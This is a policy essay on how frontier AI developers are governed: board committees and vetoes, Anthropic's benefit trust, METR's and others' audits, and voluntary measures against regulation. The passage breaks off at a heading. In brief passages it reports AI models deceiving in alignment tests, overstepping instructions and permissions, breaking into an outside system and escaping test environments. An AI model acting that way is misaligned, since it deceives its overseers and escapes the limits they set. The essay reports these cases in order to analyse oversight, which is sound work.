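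OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's researchers raised concerns about the model and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that in OpenAI's alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task.

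These sources show that OpenAI stopped its own models and that staff concerns led to at least one of the decisions. They do not show whether Altman, another executive or the Safety Advisory Group made the final call on GPT-6.1, or whether Kolter's committee took part. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private or learned of the decision afterwards. OpenAI could answer both questions in one sentence without revealing anything about the model.

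Jackson gives the company credit for the decision but thinks no private company should be making it. The same executives could have decided the other way, and the public would probably not have known there was anything to decide.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose some of its directors. In 2023 the company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees who own no Anthropic shares. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds a class of share that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five and later a majority. It elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

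The trust cannot directly stop a model's release. If trustees thought a release planned for next week was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace enough of them, and the new directors would then have to instruct the chief executive. That could take more than a week. The trust is better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether the board as a whole takes safety seriously enough.

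The trust's influence is hard to see from outside, even on decisions that aren't urgent. Anthropic's rules called for the board to consult the trust before changing the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and in February 2026 the company still dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change or objected unsuccessfully.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, and some safeguard is reasonable, since only existing trustees elect new ones. But if the trust ever blocked something very profitable, investors would have a strong reason to use this power.

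### Five choices in designing a committee

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for a company that wants such a board to reduce risks from AI: what the board should be responsible for, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it needs. The paper lists options instead of recommending one design, and the cases above help in choosing among them.

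A committee could review releases, advise directors, interpret the company's principles or hear from whistleblowers. If it does all of these, it may have little time for any one release. Its remit also has to cover models before release. A committee that reviews only public releases would have had no formal role in OpenAI's summer incidents, because those models were still in training or testing.

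**Legal structure.** A committee inside the company gets information more easily, but a separate legal body is harder to close. Meta used a separate body for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and agreed to treat its rulings on individual posts as binding. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

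Google's council failed partly because employees had no say in choosing its members and rejected one of them. Consulting staff beforehand might have exposed the problem. Members also need fixed terms and protection from being dismissed for their votes, and they should not own shares that would gain value from a release. These conditions exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, so a committee may need technical staff more than famous members.

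Axon was able to override a clear majority of its board because the board's votes were not binding. A committee with binding votes has to settle how many votes a decision needs and what happens after a tie or a missed meeting.

Directors often meet a few times a year and read what managers send them. To challenge a test result, they would need someone who can rerun the test, with access to the model and some computing power. A budget that managers cannot cut would let directors pay for outside advice.

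### Asking who can say no

A more recent paper concentrates on the individuals behind these structures. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still matters, and to answer for it if they don't. They want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

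- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A company's press office could answer all three questions with generalities, so the paper requires each answer to include at least a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. "We have not yet stopped anything" is acceptable if true. OpenAI's public account of GPT-6.1 includes a date and a real stop, but it names only the person who explained the decision.

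Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a decision register, in which a company would record each important decision before acting on it. Each entry would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would see a summary. The names of junior staff who objected would be kept confidential, but not the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

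The register would cover more than releases. By the time a model is ready for release, staff have already decided which training environments to filter and which incidents to treat as minor. A committee that sees only the release decision may find it very hard to stop it.

The paper acknowledges that recording the name of a manager who ignores a warning achieves little if the manager faces no consequences. But people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper would therefore judge a decision by whether the person who made it had disclosed the evidence and answered objections, even if it turned out badly.

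The paper supports its ideas with 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors. These show that the ideas are familiar, but the authors chose the examples themselves and do not offer them as proof. Three authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, a register is cheap, and one company could start one without waiting for competitors.

### A failed test five days before launch

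Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday the 15th, but on Wednesday the 10th the model fails one of 20 safety tests. Testers gave it 100 computer tasks, and it exceeded its permissions three times when the limit was one. The product team thinks the instructions were ambiguous and wants to rerun the test.

A rerun can mislead. If the model really oversteps on 3% of tasks, it has about a 19% chance of passing any one rerun by luck, and a 48% chance of passing at least one of three. Five days is plenty of time for three reruns. The company should combine the results of all the runs, or fix the model before testing it again.

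Now compare two charters. Under the advisory charter, the chief executive appoints seven members who "may advise on any safety matter". Under the other, the board appoints seven members, and the key clause reads:

> Nobody may release a model that has failed a safety test unless the committee approves. Approval requires at least four votes at a meeting attended by at least five members.

| Date | Advisory charter | Charter with a veto |
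|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 | The head of testing tells the product team | The head of testing tells the committee, and the release software locks |
| Friday 12 | The chair hears about the failure; four members meet and all advise a delay | Four members meet, one too few to decide; the model stays locked |
| Sunday 14 | The chief executive decides to launch and fix the fault later | Six members meet and split 3–3; the model stays locked |
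| Monday 15 | The company releases the model | Engineers start work on the fault |
| Tuesday 23 | The fix is ready after eight days of public use | The repaired model commits one violation in 500 tasks; the committee approves it 5–1 |
| Wednesday 24 | The company updates the model | The company releases the model, nine days late |

The committees in the two columns are about equally worried, though the advisers are unanimous and the members with a veto are evenly split. The outcomes differ because, if the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead under the advisory charter and is delayed under the charter that grants a veto.

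A quorum rule can help or hinder a release, depending on what happens if the committee does not vote. If each of the seven members has a 70% chance of being free at short notice, there is about a 35% chance that fewer than the five needed for a quorum can attend. If the charter gave the committee a veto but let the release go ahead without a vote, executives could avoid a veto about a third of the time by calling the meeting late. When the default is no release, they have a strong reason to give members early notice and complete evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts also defaults to stopping.

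The veto has drawbacks. If the product team was right about the ambiguous instructions, the company lost nine days over a badly written test. Members who face a locked release every month may start approving releases out of habit. The charter also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because delaying them could make users less safe. It could let the chair and one other member approve those fixes.

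Executives could also try to avoid the clause by moving the test to a list of "research" evaluations that do not count, or by describing the model as a minor update. The charter should therefore let the committee decide which tests count and which models the clause covers.

A decision register would improve even the advisory charter. Before launch, the chief executive would have to record that four members had advised a delay and explain in writing why those members were wrong. Some chief executives would launch anyway, but others might delay if they could not write a convincing explanation.

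### Whether formal powers hold up under pressure

Sceptics can point to OpenAI, whose directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The dismissal lasted less than five days because the directors had less leverage than the staff and investors. Founders can be just as hard to overrule. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who block a release, and the independent directors know this.

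People who hold a formal power may also never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its milder powers, but not its strongest ones, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

But dismissing a popular founder is about the most provocative thing a board can do. Staff who would leave over that might accept a nine-day delay, especially if their own colleagues had found the fault. A veto is also easier to enforce than a dismissal, because the company can keep running while one model stays locked. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 caused no comparable revolt, but this is weak evidence because the executives apparently supported the pauses. A committee stopping a release that the chief executive wanted would be a better test, but no AI company has publicly reported such a case.

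Formal powers have clearly changed some larger decisions. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general had influence because the nonprofit had legal control of the business and they had a duty to protect its charitable purpose. That legal structure had remained in place after the board lost to Altman 18 months earlier, so outsiders could still defend it. If OpenAI's explanation is accurate, the slowdown of Astra in August 2026 is another example, because the framework had specified the company's response before anyone knew which model it would affect.

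A veto can also work without anyone using it. Executives who expect the committee to refuse may fix a model before asking for approval, and outsiders would see only an ordinary launch. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of a committee's influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

Formal powers seem worth having, but a committee that first tries to use its veto during a crisis, against a united management, will probably lose. It would do better to test the veto earlier on something small. For example, it could hold back a minor update for two days to check that the lock works, that executives respect it and that the evidence arrives on time. If the chief executive refuses to allow even that, the directors will learn while the stakes are still low that they can't rely on their veto.

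## Having outsiders audit, certify and grade the company

Directors who can veto a release still rely on evidence from the company's own staff, and the public sees little of that evidence. Outsiders can check it, but the value of their check depends on what the company lets them see. A certifier reads procedures and a sample of records. An evaluator with inside access can study internal data and question staff. A rater works from published documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. The company could call any of these an independent assessment, but only the evaluator gets close to the evidence needed to judge whether a model is safe.

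### Certifying the management system

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certifier, preferably one that a national accreditation body has checked, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers of AI management systems must know and how they must work. The process usually runs as follows:

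1. The company and the certifier agree which products and activities the certificate will cover.
2. In stage 1, auditors read the company's policies, risk assessments and list of controls, and decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The company must correct any major failure before it can have a certificate.
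4. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years.
5. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers part of the system, and carry out another full audit before the certificate expires.

Amazon announced a certificate in November 2024 for four of its cloud services, including Bedrock, through which it sells access to its own and other developers' models. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, issued by the American firm Schellman. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI products.

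None of these certificates shows that a model is safe, because the auditors do not test models against any limit on danger. A company can pass an audit of its quality system and still sell a defective product, as one maker of medical devices did. From 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors' visits, which TÜV announced in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants. The EU later required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits.

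Nobody has accused an AI developer of anything similar. But Anthropic had been certified for a year when Claude first broke into an outside computer system during a test, in January 2026. The certifier may have done its job well, since good procedures and records do not rule out a fault in a test environment. A customer can reasonably infer from a certificate that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and keeps records of it.

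### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The most thorough example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

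The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also learned when each model became available to most employees. Public release dates leave out models that staff are already using to build the next generation.

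*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR analysed the company's records, so it could have missed a problem that those records left out.

#### What METR estimated

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators did not all agree on this estimate, and a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

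The main public evidence on how much progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. From the published figures alone, a reader could conclude that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR is more confident in "about twice", partly because of evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish.

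METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher told them hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

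#### How the August report differed from the private version

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

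Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling. The uncertainty was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, but readers of the public version would have thought the company was clearly below the threshold. METR did agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

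Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued the day after publication that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later. METR's findings may have hastened the decision, but the company had already warned investors that week that it might "imminently" reach the threshold.

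#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. For anyone worried about the pace of AI, that is a safety reason to withhold it. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

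One useful protection in METR's terms was that it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full version on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for not publishing the full version don't justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private.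 That seems right, although Anthropic would have to trust the committee to prevent leaks.

#### How independent METR is

METR's terms have varied a good deal, even within a few months:

| METR's work | What it worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
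| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact; removed most of the best evidence |
| Team of six inside the company, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools, with nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; can require some redactions |

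The details come from METR (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and two news reports on the embedded team, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The loss of a veto is an improvement. But the evaluators who saw the most also had the most material to leave out of their reports, and deeper access may keep producing reports that the public has to take on trust.

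METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used the company's models for free. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks such precautions fall far short. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom work in the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would exclude many of the staff with such ties, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

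METR's findings suggest that it doesn't simply protect its friends. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since. Six months later, it also criticised the August report.

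Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Midway through the autumn work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot cancel part of its own examination. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and this pressure would exist even if nobody at Anthropic mentioned it.

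### The AI Safety Index

Raters do not need a company's permission, so they can cover developers that would never give METR access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies replied. xAI, which had replied in the past, did not.

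Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, using written scales that describe absolute standards. They decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability, summer 2026 |
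|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | D− |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Anthropic led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI came first for its wider range of tests and outside testers. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Some of the index's recommendations are specific enough for a board to act on. One is that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and another is that Google DeepMind say which internal body can halt a release without executives' agreement.

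Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. With seven reviewers and six areas, one reviewer raising one of OpenAI's grades from C to B would have added 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.024, to its score. The institute has also added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, so the editions are not strictly comparable. Meta's lead over the companies below it is much too large for these factors to explain.

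The governance grade also covers less than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. An excellent internal audit team might not raise a company's governance grade at all, although a separate area covers how safety frameworks assign responsibility.

#### What the raters could not see

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official statements are true and cannot assess things like how much they spend on protecting model weights. A company can improve its grade by publishing more, as with the scoring of the 2023 White House pledges.

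OpenAI's first place in risk assessment shows how much an outside rater can miss. OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute could not have known about this, but an evaluator inside the company might have.

#### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, though a company could have excellent safety practices and disagree with the proposed ban. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

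Those are only two of 37 indicators, and the institute chose reviewers it judged free of conflicts of interest. Still, one of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, signed the superintelligence statement, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Their views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Readers cannot check this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and set no fixed weights. It does publish the evidence it gave reviewers, so a sceptic could ask a different panel to grade the same material.

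### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

METR and the institute avoid the most familiar conflict of interest in auditing, because the companies they examine do not pay them. Under the White House accord, each signatory will probably hire an auditor that will want to keep the contract.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

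The researchers changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants then cut their pollution. The changes were tested together, so the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect.

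Pooled funding would be fairly easy to copy. AI developers could pay into a common fund according to revenue, and someone else could assign the auditors. Having a second team repeat the measurements would be harder, because it would need the same access to secret systems as the first.

Auditors can also have other business to protect. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it names Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which Accenture would train about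 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help clients use it. Accenture is big enough to survive without that business, but the employees who sell those services would not welcome a damning report.

**Rotation** is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to the people they check. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that even bank examiners, who have legal powers, were often too deferential to the banks. But a new auditor has to learn the company first. In Italy, where listed companies must periodically change audit firms, Mara Cameran and colleagues found signs that the quality of audited accounts was lower in a newly appointed firm's first three years. Rotating individuals, as US law requires for the partner who leads a financial audit, looks more practical for frontier AI than rotating organisations, because there are so few qualified evaluators.

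**Accreditation** would let a separate body check the auditors. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after Enron. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately pick risky ones. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly certify auditors too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect less from accreditation in AI. Accountants check standardised claims by settled methods, whereas AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. An accreditor could test whether auditors are honest and technically able, but not yet whether they follow the right method.

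Access rights may matter most for METR's kind of work. A contract could list the data an evaluator will see, bar the company from dropping a check once work has begun, and guarantee publication by a fixed date. It could also send disputed redactions to a neutral expert who has read the full text. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review, so the right to choose which records to inspect is more useful than a larger set that the company picks.

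### Questions to ask of any audit claim

| Question | Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR's November assessment | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the check cover? | The management system | The pace of research, and AI's share in it | Nine companies' conduct in six areas |
| What could the checkers see? | Procedures and sampled records | Internal data and staff, but no hands-on use of unreleased models | Public documents and five survey responses |
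| What standard did they use? | ISO/IEC 42001 | No agreed standard; Anthropic's own past pace | Grading scales and reviewers' judgment |
| Who paid? | Anthropic | METR, apart from free use of models | The institute |
| What did they publish? | The certificate, but not the auditors' detailed findings | Conclusions, some evidence and a list of what is missing | The evidence and average grades |

Scope is the easiest of these to overlook. A company launching a model could truthfully announce that auditors found no serious problems, even if they examined only its cloud service.

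## Choosing between voluntary measures and regulation

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic could remove material from what METR published. A law could make such an examination compulsory and specify who sees the full report. But laws can cover the wrong models, take years to come into force or depend on an agency without enough staff. Both approaches work less well in practice than in theory, so the comparison below relies on what each has done.

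### How they compare

| | Voluntary measures | Regulation | Usually stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that sign | Every company that meets the legal definition | Regulation |
| Speed | Weeks or months | Often years, though emergency orders take days | Voluntary |
| Expertise | Staff who build the models | A few specialists, usually on lower pay | Voluntary |
| Access to information | Outsiders see what the company allows | Can be compulsory, but some laws require only summaries | Regulation, if the law grants access |
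| Sanctions | Embarrassment, loss of membership | Fines, court orders, bans | Regulation |
| Public accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To voters and courts | Regulation, if the rules are public |
| Durability | The company can change its mind | Hard to repeal, easier to postpone | Regulation |

The White House accord covers six companies and leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer. A law can cover companies that refuse to cooperate, but only if they fit its definition. California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses the same threshold. It would let officials raise the number by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have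 to amend the act to cover those models.

Voluntary measures are usually faster than regulation. The six companies signed the accord in September 2026, and their first deadlines fall in December. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In the United States, a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But governments can move quickly when they already have the power to act, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June.

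Companies also know more about their models than regulators do, but the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show that a company's expertise does not guarantee safety. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive pilot training, and the regulator knew too little to notice that it was being misled. A government can hire its own experts, as Britain has for its AI Security Institute, but it has to pay them enough to stay.

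Legal powers do not always give regulators more information than companies share voluntarily. California receives summaries of companies' risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the state to verify the summaries. METR therefore saw more at Anthropic by invitation than it would have seen in California's routine reports. The FRONTIER Act would go further, giving licensed inspectors access to unredacted records, staff and systems at the largest developers.

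Large fines matter less if regulators rarely impose them. The EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, did not fine one until December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. Enforcement took five years to improve this much, and a frontier AI model may be obsolete after one year.

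Voters can remove a government that regulates badly only if they know what it is doing. The current US framework for reviewing frontier models is secret, which makes it harder to scrutinize than a company's published safety policy. Regulation can also be reversed or delayed, just as voluntary commitments can. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on reporting large training runs, and the EU postponed its own deadlines.

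### How laws use industry's rules

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by setting a broad duty and letting others write the details. The EU's AI Act does this by requiring high-risk systems to have suitable data and human oversight, among other things. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify what those requirements mean. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

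Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a listed standard on data quality. A regulator who thinks the data are biased must show why following the standard was not enough. A competitor that ignores the standard may still comply with the law, but it has to prove that it does.

This works only if the standards exist. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. Partly for that reason, in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, moving most of them from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The EU had relied on industry's experts to write the standards, and their slow committee work helped delay a law that was already in force. Gardhouse and colleagues add that industry's role in writing standards could weaken what the law requires of AI agents.

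Companies cannot fill the gap with ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate against it does not bring the presumption.

#### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models, which include frontier models, have separate rules and a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

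Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although it does not give them a full presumption of conformity. Meta did not sign, so it has to convince the Commission in some other way, but the Act's duties apply to it too. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

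#### State laws

California's SB 53 makes companies' own frameworks enforceable and applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires developers to register, which Kwon and Casper note will help the state know whom it is regulating. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315.

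These laws have the side effect of giving a company's lawyers a reason to make its framework vaguer. Anyone can prove that a company broke a promise to run a trial with 600 volunteers, but a company that promised only "appropriate testing" is much harder to fine.

In an early dispute over California's SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If California had reviewed the framework beforehand, it could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording.

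### Making a broken promise expensive

Existing laws can also punish a broken safety promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised testing every model for dangerous capabilities but secretly skipped some tests would be a clear example. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because the company may have intended to keep it when it made it.

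The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy. Seven years later, it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency later demanded testimony from executives. A subpoena does not mean that either company broke the law, but it can force a company to hand over documents,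 which a voluntary auditor cannot do.

Private lawsuits can do the same. In 2026 families affected by a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI. The company had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its staff had debated whether to alert the police. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. If courts hold companies liable in such cases, executives will have a financial reason to take warnings from safety staff seriously.

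Companies may also have a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, since a plaintiff's lawyers could use them. A duty to keep safety records would help counter this. Like FINRA's fines, lawsuits usually come too late to prevent the harm. They can even punish caution. In September, subscribers sued OpenAI and three competitors under antitrust law, objecting to the companies slowing down together.

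### Does the threat of law make self-regulation work?

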